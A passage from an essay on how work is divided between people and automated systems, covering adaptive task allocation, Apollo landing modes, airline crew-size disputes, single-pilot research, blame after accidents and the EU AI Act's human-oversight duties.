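with the cost measured on the same scale as the benefit of a correct answer. The program has to learn both probabilities from past cases, including some that people decided. This makes it different from a program that passes on whatever it is unsure about. If the program has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a blurred scan and the doctor has only a 55 per cent chance, the program should keep the case.

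Researchers in this field typically treat the burden of passing a case to a person as constant, an assumption that *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises. A hospital department or a fraud team can handle only so many cases an hour, and every case the program passes on makes the others wait longer. In a simple queue model with random arrivals, a team that can handle 10 cases an hour and receives 8 takes half an hour on average to finish each one, including the wait. If the program sends it one more case an hour, the average doubles to an hour. A case worth passing on when the team is quiet may therefore not be worth passing on when it is busy.

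The program may also have to choose which person to ask. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) propose a method for patient-care robots that get stuck. It aims to send each failure to the most competent operator while reducing the operators' workload and keeping interruptions short.

An invented example shows how much depends on sorting the cases well. Suppose 80 per cent of cases are routine and 20 per cent are unusual. The machine gets 95 per cent of the routine cases right and 60 per cent of the unusual ones, while the person gets 90 and 85 per cent. Ideally, the machine would take every routine case and the person every unusual one. A more realistic sorter would send a fifth of the routine cases to the person and a fifth of the unusual ones to the machine.

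| Arrangement | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Person alone | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Perfect sorting | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Sorting with a fifth of each kind misplaced | 94% | 80% | 91.2% |
| The same sorting, after the person's skill fades | 92% | 68% | 87.2% |

Even with an imperfect sorter, the person and the machine together do better than either alone. They would keep this advantage until the sorter misplaced about 44 per cent of each kind of case. But the person now sees only 32 per cent of the cases, and half of those are routine ones that the sorter sent by mistake.

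The last row assumes that the person loses skill through disuse, as Bainbridge feared, and gets only 80 per cent of the routine cases and 70 per cent of the unusual ones right. The combination is then slightly worse than the machine alone. The sorter would have to misplace fewer than one case in seven to make the person's help worthwhile. In practice the sorter might become less accurate, if it still relied on old records of the person's performance.

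An organisation that looked only at these results might remove the person. It could instead give some of the work back, as Parasuraman and colleagues did in 1996. Suppose the sorter sends the person another 100 routine cases in every 1,000. If this practice preserves the person's skill completely, the system loses 5 correct answers but avoids losing 40. If it does not help at all, the system loses 15 in addition to the 40. The practice is worthwhile if it prevents more than 30 per cent of the loss, but the organisation would have to measure the person's skill over months or years to find out whether it does.

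## Can designing for cooperation replace dividing the work?

With adaptive automation, functions can move between a person and a machine, but the designer still has to decide who does each one at any moment. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) proposed replacing the question of "who does what" with "How do we make them get along together?" They argued that automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer who divides up the work by studying how it is done today is planning a job that will no longer exist once the machine is running.

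They attacked the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. De Winter and Dodou trace the name to a 1997 paper by Sarter and colleagues, and quote Dekker and Woods as rejecting the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". This goes further than Jordan's complementarity, which took each partner's strengths as given and tried to combine them. If Dekker and Woods are right, combining person and machine changes what the person is good at. A controller whose computer predicts flight paths may become better at planning half an hour ahead but worse at noticing a wrong prediction, and the designer's original comparison would include neither change.

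### Software that was supposed to change nothing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous the myth can be. Erik Hollnagel and Dekker recount in *The ironies of human factors* that Boeing insisted pilots who had flown earlier 737s needed no training for the new model. To get the MAX certified, Boeing had added software to smooth out the differences between it and its predecessors, without the pilots or airlines knowing. In two fatal accidents, the software took over and put the aircraft into a dive.

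The pilots now had to recognise that a program was pushing the nose down and stop it, though on paper their job had not changed. Nobody had prepared them for this new task, because the case for the software depended on their work staying the same.

A defender of function allocation could answer that a proper allocation would have exposed the problem. If the designers had written down that the pilots and a program shared control of the aircraft's pitch, someone might have asked what the pilots needed to know about the program. Hollnagel and Dekker tell the story in a few sentences, mainly to criticise how the industry uses training. The story shows how dangerous it can be to assume that work will stay the same, but it doesn't show that allocating functions leads designers to assume this.

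They also describe a less dramatic case, from a 1996 study of operating rooms that had installed a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The standard displays did not let the staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, set the sensors to zero, chose which readings would appear in one window and called that window up. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the technicians had to set it up again every time. The new system had added to the technicians' work even though nothing had broken down.

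### When should the controller step in?

In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves apart from other traffic. Controllers would become managers who intervened only in exceptional situations. This looks like a simple transfer of routine work from controllers to pilots.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested the idea before anyone had built the system. They taught its rules to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, then gave them invented incidents to resolve together, such as a radio failure, a thunderstorm and a loss of cabin pressure. If the controllers intervened early, they had little evidence to justify it, reduced the flow of traffic and added to their own workload, but if they waited, they had to take over while the situation was deteriorating.

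An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to choose its threshold, and Dekker and Woods concluded that the alarm typically comes too early or too late. They distinguished an *anomaly*, something unusual in the traffic, from an *exception*, a judgment that the people dealing with it are not coping. Two aircraft converging on one runway are an anomaly. If the pilots have agreed who will land first, there is no exception, but an alarm that measures only distance will still sound.

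These participants had no time to develop the habits that come with years in the new job, so the study can show what difficulties might arise but not how common they would be. Dekker and Woods accepted this limitation because designers become less willing to change a system as it nears completion.

A designer would not find the function "decide when to intervene" by dividing up the existing work, because in the old system the controller directs every aircraft. The designer could add it to the list of functions and allocate it like any other, but would first have to imagine or simulate the new work. None of the replies to Dekker and Woods seems to me to refute this part of their case.

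### What any division should satisfy

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, kept allocation but listed five requirements that any division of work should meet, instead of looking for the best division. The table shows how the requirements apply to air traffic.

| Requirement | How a division could fail it |
|---|---|
| Each person or machine can do each of its functions | The computer has to choose a remedy in a case outside its rules |
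| Each can do all of its functions together | The controller can do every job separately, but four arrive in the same minute |
| The coordination is manageable | The computer keeps interrupting the controller while he talks to pilots |
| The division fits the way the work unfolds | A pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed, and each upsets the other |
| Designers choose the division deliberately and early | The company buys the software first and gives the staff whatever it doesn't do |

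Feigh and Pritchett separate *taskwork*, the functions needed to reach the goal, from *teamwork*, the work of coordinating whoever performs them. Every division of the taskwork creates its own teamwork. In the "computer advises" arrangement for the runway, for example, the controller instructs the pilots and the computer checks that they comply. To check, the computer needs the instruction, so the controller must enter it or the designer must find another way to capture it. Getting the instruction to the computer is not among the original five functions, and it would be unnecessary if the controller checked compliance himself.

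The second requirement is easy to underestimate because automation usually reduces a person's average workload. A control room still needs enough people for its worst few minutes, just as a fire station needs enough crew for a fire. Feigh and Pritchett also want each performer's functions to form a coherent role. Predicting paths and choosing a remedy rely on much the same picture of the traffic, which is some reason to keep them together even if a machine is better at one and a person at the other.

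### Answering for the machine's decision

Sometimes a machine has the authority to act while a person remains responsible for the result. Feigh and Pritchett explain that without good grounds for judging the machine's decisions, the person has to trust it, and often trusts it too much or too little. Suppose a computer sends instructions to aircraft and a controller is responsible for them. He fails to supervise if he lets a bad instruction stand, and interferes if he cancels a good one. Others will call either mistake human error, although the designer put him in that position.

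Such supervision is possible only if the controller has time to judge every instruction the computer sends. If he needs 20 seconds for each one, checking 120 instructions an hour takes 40 minutes. Checking 200 would take 67 minutes, so he couldn't supervise them all, even if his job description required it.

The designer could slow the computer down, return some decisions to the controller, or have him check only a sample of its instructions. The organisation could also make somebody else answerable for the ones he can't check. Feigh and Pritchett point out that a machine's advice can in effect become an order if the person is too busy or poorly informed to judge it.

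They think designers set a lower standard for machines than for people. When we give a colleague a job, we consider whether he can do the work and whether he can answer for the result. With a machine, designers commonly consider only whether it can do the work under expected conditions.

Responsibility can also lead people to hold back a capable machine. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish *self-sufficiency*, how well a machine can manage without help, from *self-directedness*, how free it is to act without outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A buyer who asks for more autonomy may get such a machine,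 because the word "autonomous" covers both qualities.

### Designing the help as well as the work

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a practical way to approach the question of how people and machines can get along. It focuses on *interdependence*, the relationships through which people and machines manage what they need from each other in a joint activity. Some needs are "hard", meaning that the work can't continue without help, as when a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has to move something heavier. Others are "soft", meaning that a partner could manage alone but does better with help such as a warning or a progress report.

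Meeting one need often creates another. For example, a blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

The designer starts with a table listing every function, the abilities it requires, who might perform it and who might help. Colours show how well each candidate could perform or help.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
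| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The completed table shows where one partner needs or could use the other's help. The designer chooses which of these relationships to support, then works out what each partner must be able to do about the other:

- **Observe:** see the other's relevant state and what it has to go on.
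- **Predict:** anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Direct:** influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to provide enough of each for the chosen relationship, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### The table for two runway functions

Suppose the air traffic computer receives radar data and has rules for standard conflicts, but does not receive pilots' radio messages. A designer might assess two of the functions as follows.

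| Function | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the paths | Computer: yellow, as it misses what pilots say | Controller: yellow, as he can enter a pilot's change of plan |
| Predict the paths | Controller: orange, as he can't work out every path in heavy traffic | Computer: orange, as it must calculate the rest |
| Choose a remedy | Computer: orange, as it has rules only for standard cases | Controller: orange, as he must make a plan when no rule fits |
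| Choose a remedy | Controller: yellow, as he may overlook a third aircraft | Computer: yellow, as it can check his plan against the other traffic |

The designer must still choose an arrangement, because the colours do not determine one. If the designer has the computer predict the paths and the controller choose the remedy, with each helping the other, the designer then lists what that requires.

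| Function | Who | Must observe | Must predict | Must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the paths | Controller | The predicted paths and the data behind them | When the computer will update them | Correct an aircraft's speed or intended turn |
| Predict the paths | Computer | The controller's corrections | When he is free to answer a question | Ask him about an aircraft that leaves its expected path |
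| Choose a remedy | Controller | Which aircraft the computer's objection concerns | Whether the check will finish before he has to speak | Overrule the objection |
| Choose a remedy | Computer | His plan, before the pilots hear it | How long it has to check the plan | Warn him to wait |

An ordinary allocation would contain only two entries, "computer" and "controller". The longer version shows that the computer can check a plan in advance only if the controller enters it before he speaks, which he may not have time to do. Speech recognition could spare him the typing, but the computer would then check the plan after the pilots had heard the instruction.

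It also gives him a reason to look at the predictions, because he has to correct them. This might address the earlier worry that a controller who no longer works out paths will not understand the traffic well enough to choose a remedy, but it would take an experiment to find out.

### A robot, a hose and a script

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle, while communications were delayed by at least half a second. Their team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

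The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. They then let the operator preview each step, but he still had to abandon the script and start again if a step went wrong. Finally, they let him change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs that counted, the team used 50 scripts and ran about half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

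The operator gave 99 per cent of the robot's arm commands by dragging virtual arms on his screen. A designer choosing the best method for positioning the arms would have kept the virtual arms and dropped the older control of individual joints. But Johnson and colleagues say that without the remaining 1 per cent of commands they would have failed three of the five runs.

Winning a competition is weak evidence for a design method, since the team may have had better engineers and had also put a lot of work into its walking software. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. The history of the script is more persuasive, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator became able to see and direct more of what happened, although everyone was also gaining practice.

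### Do engineers still need an allocation?

In *Work-focused analysis and design*, Gavan Lintern accepts that the critics of function allocation have a point but warns that their remedies, if widely adopted, could "cripple our discipline". According to de Winter and Dodou, he argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up a concrete interest in allocation.

Coactive design still involves deciding "who does what", the question that Dekker and Woods wanted developers to abandon. Its table has a column for the performer, which Johnson and colleagues filled by comparing the person with the machine. They left recognising the hose to the operator because they expected any program to be less reliable, and they left balancing to the robot because an operator half a second behind could contribute little.

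Thomas Sheridan objected in 2004 that nobody had worked out what cooperation between people and machines means in useful terms. The later work on observing, predicting and directing partly answers this objection. For example, an engineer can test whether a controller can cancel an instruction before it reaches the pilots. How much the controller needs to see is still largely a matter of judgment, and Johnson and colleagues expect the choice of mechanism to remain more art than science.

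De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of cooperation don't specify whether to automate a function, and that researchers can't compare them by how well they fit the data. This is a fair criticism of the general idea, because a supporter can always blame a system's failure on poor cooperation. But researchers can test a particular design. They could give one group of controllers a system that lets them correct the computer's predicted paths, give another group the same system without that feature, and count the conflicts each group misses when the predictions are wrong. If the groups did equally well, the designer would have less reason to include the feature.

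I think designers still have to allocate functions, but the exchange adds requirements they must meet. Programmers have to know whether their software will send an instruction or wait for approval, and they can't work that out from "cooperate with the controller". But Dekker and Woods were right that assigning every function to a person or a machine does not finish the design. Even researchers who want to consider the whole organisation have kept allocation as a step. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends making it an explicit stage early in design, and repeating it.

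Research on *human-autonomy teams*, in which people work alongside machines that can act with some independence, has moved in the same direction. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternative arrangements. The trade-offs in the 2024 paper include the design of people's jobs, the division of work between people, and trust. The paper cites Dekker and Woods on the need to get beyond "who does what", but it is still about how to allocate functions.

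### Is the machine a teammate?

Johnson and colleagues wanted robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools and more like teammates. Bradshaw and colleagues defend this goal by asking what could be more troublesome in fast-moving work than a colleague who does tasks perfectly well alone but can't coordinate with others. They borrow Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines like this, which don't show what they are doing or when they will finish.

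Feigh and Pritchett also analyse automation as a team member, but list important ways it differs from a human one. Automation has no sense of responsibility, does not worry about consequences and feels no embarrassment at letting others down. In an unfamiliar situation, people generally try to keep the work going, while automation can't function properly outside its design limits. People can also usually sense whether a colleague is too busy to be interrupted, which automation historically could not do. Some of these differences depend on the technology of 2014 and may shrink, but better software does not make a machine answerable for a collision.

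The word "teammate" is useful if it reminds designers to let the machine report its condition and accept correction, but harmful if it leads the operator to expect behavior that nobody has designed. A controller might assume that a teammate would mention an aircraft running short of fuel, but the computer will report it only if it receives the fuel data and has a rule for when to interrupt.

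## Who decides the division in practice?

Designers who divide work between humans and machines answer to managers, customers and regulators, and the people who will do the work often have a union. The methods for dividing work, however, are mostly designed for someone who is free to choose. Few teams follow a formal allocation procedure, which leaves these other parties plenty of room to influence the division. They did so in the Moon landings, in a long dispute over how many people should fly an airliner, and in European law on AI.

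### Who landed on the Moon?

Apollo's lunar module carried a commander, a lunar module pilot, and a computer with an automatic landing program. Mindell's *Digital Apollo* recounts the computer's history alongside the astronauts' efforts to keep control of their spacecraft. Test pilots and astronauts wanted to be more than "spam in a can". In all six landings, the commander took over from the computer before touchdown.

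But he took over only part of the flying. NASA describes the computer's three programs for the last part of the descent as follows:

| Program | Division of the work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| P65 | The computer landed the module automatically | No commander landed with it, and engineers later deleted it |
| P66 | The commander tilted the module to move it forwards or sideways, and chose how fast it should sink; the computer worked the throttle | All six commanders landed with it |
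| P67 | The commander did everything, including the throttle | NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11, because simulations showed that it gave the pilot too much to do |

In P66, a commander descending at 5 feet per second could click a switch twice to slow to 3 feet per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. The computer also fired the small steering thrusters by itself to counter disturbances such as sloshing fuel (Eppler, 2019, *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo*).

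Eppler wanted to correct the record for the teams designing NASA's next lunar lander. Four or five decades after Apollo, he found people who believed that the crew had done all the flying, that the crew had done none of it, or that controllers on Earth had flown the module. The popular story of Apollo 11 encouraged the first belief. A program alarm nearly ended the descent, Neil Armstrong switched off the automatic mode, and, as Mindell recounts, he was praised for a triumph of human over machine. But he landed in P66, a mode in which the computer still controlled the engine.

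Ability explains why nobody landed with P67 better than it explains why nobody used P65. The commander could see craters and boulders, while the computer's radar measured only distance and speed, so he was the better judge of where to land. Mission planners had shaped the descent to let him make that judgement. For the first eight or nine minutes the crew travelled feet first with little view of the surface. Then, somewhere between 5,000 and 8,000 feet, the module tipped towards the vertical so that they could see the landing site.

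However, the commander could choose the spot by adjusting the computer's target and leave the flying to the computer. All six commanders preferred to fly the final descent themselves, and once a commander had selected P66 he could not go back to P65. Professional pride probably contributed, along with reasonable caution about P65, which nobody had ever tried on the Moon. Because nobody tried it, we can't tell from the landings whether the commanders flew the last few hundred feet better than the computer would have. Engineers eventually deleted P65 to make room for other changes, which made the commanders' preference part of the design.

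### The third seat in the cockpit

In airliners, the argument was about removing a crew member. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace it to the 1930s, when Pan American began carrying a mechanic to repair its aircraft in flight or at remote airfields. The mechanic became the flight engineer, with his own station in the cockpit.

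By 1947 airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed anyone for these duties. The unions answered that heavier traffic, complex four-engine aircraft and constant radio calls had created new ones. Most manufacturers opposed a third crew member. The exception was Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three. The only airlines in favour were the two that had committed to buying the Constellation.

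In 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The rule was easy to enforce, but weight is a crude guide to cockpit workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the rule and told manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could handle the workload. Pilots and flight engineers had also fought over which profession should occupy the third seat, and in 1961 a federal board decided in the pilots' favor in a case at one airline.

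The Boeing 737's design did little to determine how many crew members flew it. The FAA certified the aircraft in 1967 for a crew of two, but the actual number depended on the airline and the year.

| Year | Airline | Crew | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | United | Three | Arbitrators, for the length of the next union contract |
| 1971 | Aloha | Two | An arbitrator, who cited light traffic and fair weather |
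| 1973 | Wien | Three | An arbitrator, who thought its conditions were closer to United's |
| 1976 | Frontier | Two, after earlier flying with three | The company and its pilots, in a contract |
| 1979 | Wien | Two | A presidential emergency board, after a strike that began in 1977 |

Bargaining was not the only factor, since the arbitrators also considered traffic and weather. Those in the United case thought two people should be enough once crews had gained experience with the aircraft. But Wien's crew changed after a strike, and nobody had redesigned the 737 between the airline's two settlements to take over a third person's duties.

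### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified another jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Three days later President Reagan appointed McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf to examine the dispute within 120 days. They held ten days of hearings, flew as cockpit observers in two-crew and three-crew aircraft, and unanimously concluded that a crew of two was safe and that safety did not justify a third member.

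McLucas and colleagues described how to divide tasks between technology and its operators as the "fundamental question" behind the dispute. They did not answer it by comparing people with machines function by function. Their case relied mainly on what had happened in service:

- Two-person jets had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s, and their safety record was at least as good as that of three-person jets.
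- In a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 involved three-person crews, and the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of those.
- The third member had a poor view outside, which limited his value as a lookout.
- Distractions affected crews of both sizes, and the task force thought it better to remove them than to add a person.

Some of the evidence favored three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues agreed with ALPA that these crews reported fewer departures from their assigned altitude, but gave this little weight because the accident and violation rates showed no such difference. They also dismissed a United and ALPA study in which the third crew member had spotted more traffic, on the grounds that everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the result.

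Their comparison of sudden illness in two- and three-person crews is harder to accept. Of the 59 cases they counted between 1971 and 1980, 49 occurred in three-person crews, which had 1.3 times as many cases per hour flown as two-person crews. That is unsurprising, because a crew of three should have 1.5 times as many cases as a crew of two if every crew member is equally likely to fall ill. It doesn't show that larger crews are more dangerous, since one illness leaves two healthy people in a crew of three but only one in a crew of two. More usefully, they found that no known case had caused a fatal accident on a certified US airline flight, whatever the size of the crew.

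The task force also accepted that the standard method of measuring workload, adding up the time spent on visible tasks, missed mental work. ALPA wanted each new aircraft tested with both two and three people. McLucas and colleagues refused because they thought no practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from those of training, personality and cockpit design.

They acknowledged that both sides had economic interests but denied that either was thinking only of jobs or profits. Pilots would lose work if unnecessary wages ruined their airline, and a manufacturer whose aircraft crashed would lose sales. That seems right, but economic interests can still influence people, who can sincerely hold views they absorbed from the job they want to keep. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots in crews of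 two tended to think they were.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed to cut crews further on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Under *extended minimum crew operations*, an airliner would carry two pilots, and one would fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other slept. The manufacturers argue that existing automation, combined with more advanced systems, new procedures and training, could make this possible, and might eventually allow one pilot to fly the whole flight alone.

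The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether the arrangement could be as safe as keeping two pilots at work. *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is. The researchers drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator studies. In one of the simulator studies, a pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes at a time.

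Their main worries concern things that a second pilot does almost without anyone noticing:

- **Noticing illness.** In one simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect that a pilot was incapacitated. Heart monitors and eye trackers do not yet detect it as reliably, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- **Checking decisions.** In one simulated emergency, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only when the second pilot came back.
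- **Taking over.** A person who has just woken can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or deciding for the first 15, and most participants found it difficult to obey, particularly if the woken pilot was the captain.

Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the lone pilot could not leave the seat for two and a half hours and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits.

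Rutten and colleagues also reported results that favour the manufacturers. In their simulator, crews dealt with an engine fire just as well when one pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But few crews took part, and the woken pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started. More importantly, the manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. They therefore conclude that the case for the new arrangement is unproven, not that the arrangement is dangerous.

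The idea is meant to put fewer pilots on long flights. But Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit, because the existing limits on pilots' hours would still apply, and they found no sign that regulators intended to relax them. Any saving in wages therefore depends on those limits at least as much as on what the automation can do.

Pilots' unions oppose the proposal. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, ALPA contends that the proposal's supporters want smaller crews "simply to reduce costs". Elsewhere ALPA gives safety reasons much like the researchers', including that two pilots sitting side by side coordinate through nods and gestures. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told an assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency that it doubted anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. That goes well beyond the European finding, which concerns present technology.

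The unions' objections still carry weight, even though ALPA once fought just as hard for a crew of three and now calls two pilots an airliner's most important safety feature. The second reduction leaves the pilot with a sleeping colleague, whereas the first left one who could check his decisions and take over if he collapsed.

EASA is not bound by its contractors' report, but it has paused its research on single-pilot operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported in June that such operations would first require more research and new technology. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) linked the pause to union opposition and technical doubts, and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. European pilots regard the idea as stalled for now, according to Pilot Careers' *EASA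 report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

Both inquiries left the crew of two in place, in 1981 because the task force could not find a benefit from the third crew member, and in 2025 because the researchers could not show that a lone pilot would do no harm. The task force had better evidence because it could look back on some fifteen years of two-person jets. Still, both inquiries reached the limits of what anyone could measure, and the outcome then depended on which side had to prove its case. Choosing that side is a judgment about acceptable risk, which cannot be settled by comparing abilities.

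### Who takes the blame

Law and custom can also hold people responsible for systems they barely control, a mismatch that Feigh and Pritchett described. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to these people after an accident. They absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*.

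Her clearest example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let water escape from around the core. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

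The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut down the emergency pumps that the automation had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

A *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it criticised the plant's management and control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error. Other people had designed a control room without a reading the operators needed, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the same pipe.

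The concept can excuse too much, however. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off pumps that were working correctly, and Elish agrees that this made the accident worse. To say that they took more than their share of the blame, we need an independent estimate of how much control they had. Without one, the concept would apply to anyone present when a machine fails. The estimate is fairly easy at Three Mile Island, because the instruments misled the operators. It is harder for Air France flight 447, which Elish also counts as an example. After the airspeed readings failed, the pilots had several minutes in an aircraft that could still have recovered, and she accepts that they had enough information to react. Her argument there relies on how poorly their training and cockpit had prepared them.

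People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the timing mattered, because the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

She writes about public blame, but she also shows how official rules can put the blame on the human. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. They also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the autopilot does this and the pilot then loses control, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially failed.

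### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to give the overseer real control beforehand. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants or judging whether people are creditworthy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

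- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article applies first to the provider. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places these duties on the individual overseer, which gives that person some protection against becoming a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

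Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk, the context and how independently the system works. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a provider could choose among several of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The rules are stricter for systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers have assigned this check directly to people, and the requirement applies however accurate the software becomes.

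Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50. The recruiter may reject any recommendation and can switch the software off. But if the software wrongly ranks a strong applicant 900th, she will never see the application, so she can't correct the mistake. She could catch some of these mistakes if the employer also gave her a random sample of low-ranked applications and the time to read them. Her control depends on that staffing decision by the employer as well as on the software.

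The duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance may not achieve much alone, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent over-reliance. An employer could test the oversight by planting bad rankings and counting how many the recruiter catches.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Until the duties apply, an employer may still provide such oversight voluntarily, but has to fund it from the same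 budget as everything else.

### Who should take part

In *Function allocation in complex systems*, Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd called for the people who commission and use a system to share these decisions with its designers. They asked all participants to base their choices on evidence, discuss them in terms of risk, and work through possible futures with methods such as scenario planning.

For the lone pilot in cruise, this could mean bringing airlines, pilots, cabin crew and regulators together before a manufacturer fixes the cockpit design. They might consider an engine failure an hour after the second pilot has gone to sleep. The airline would have to say what it expects to save, and the pilots would have to say what they would need to cope. McLucas and colleagues made a similar but smaller recommendation when they urged the FAA to add working airline pilots to the teams that certify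 new aircraft.

Users had a say in the crew disputes, but they exercised it through strikes and arbitration after manufacturers had built the aircraft. An earlier discussion could change the design, but somebody would still have to decide when the parties' interests conflicted. The participants would also need the facts, and Rutten and colleagues could not get details of the manufacturers' systems even with a regulator's backing.

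Involving more people in the decision also cannot extend what people and machines can do. NASA's astronauts wanted control, but simulations showed that P67 overloaded the pilot, which ruled it out. Even if airlines and pilots agreed to let one pilot sleep, sensors would still be worse than a colleague at noticing that the other pilot had fallen ill.

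## Which of the 1951 human advantages remain?

The 1951 Fitts report claimed that humans had six advantages, but only over the machines of the day. Sensors that detect a pilot's illness may improve.

### What people believed in 2015

De Winter and Hancock wanted to know whether people thought the 1951 list was out of date. They asked 249 engineering master's students and, through a crowdsourcing service, 2,948 people in 103 countries whether people or machines were better at the ability in each of its 11 statements. Respondents rated machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, reversing the 1951 report, but still rated people better at improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment.

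The survey asked for opinions and didn't test detection, perception or memory, so respondents may have overrated or underrated what machines could do in 2015. Some answers might also conflict with the list but not with the report. For example, a respondent thinking of an X-ray scanner might rate machines better at detection, but the report had excluded signals that people can't perceive. De Winter and Hancock point out that the report had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements.

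The survey also predates the wide use of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and plan. Researchers have since tested these programs on the abilities that respondents still credited to people. The table gives a rough assessment of each of the six advantages as of late 2026.

| Human advantage in 1951 | Recent evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
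| Detecting faint light and sound | Instruments can register a single particle of light | Overtaken |
| Perceiving patterns | Machines do well with familiar patterns, but children carried analogies into new contexts better than language models did | Contested |
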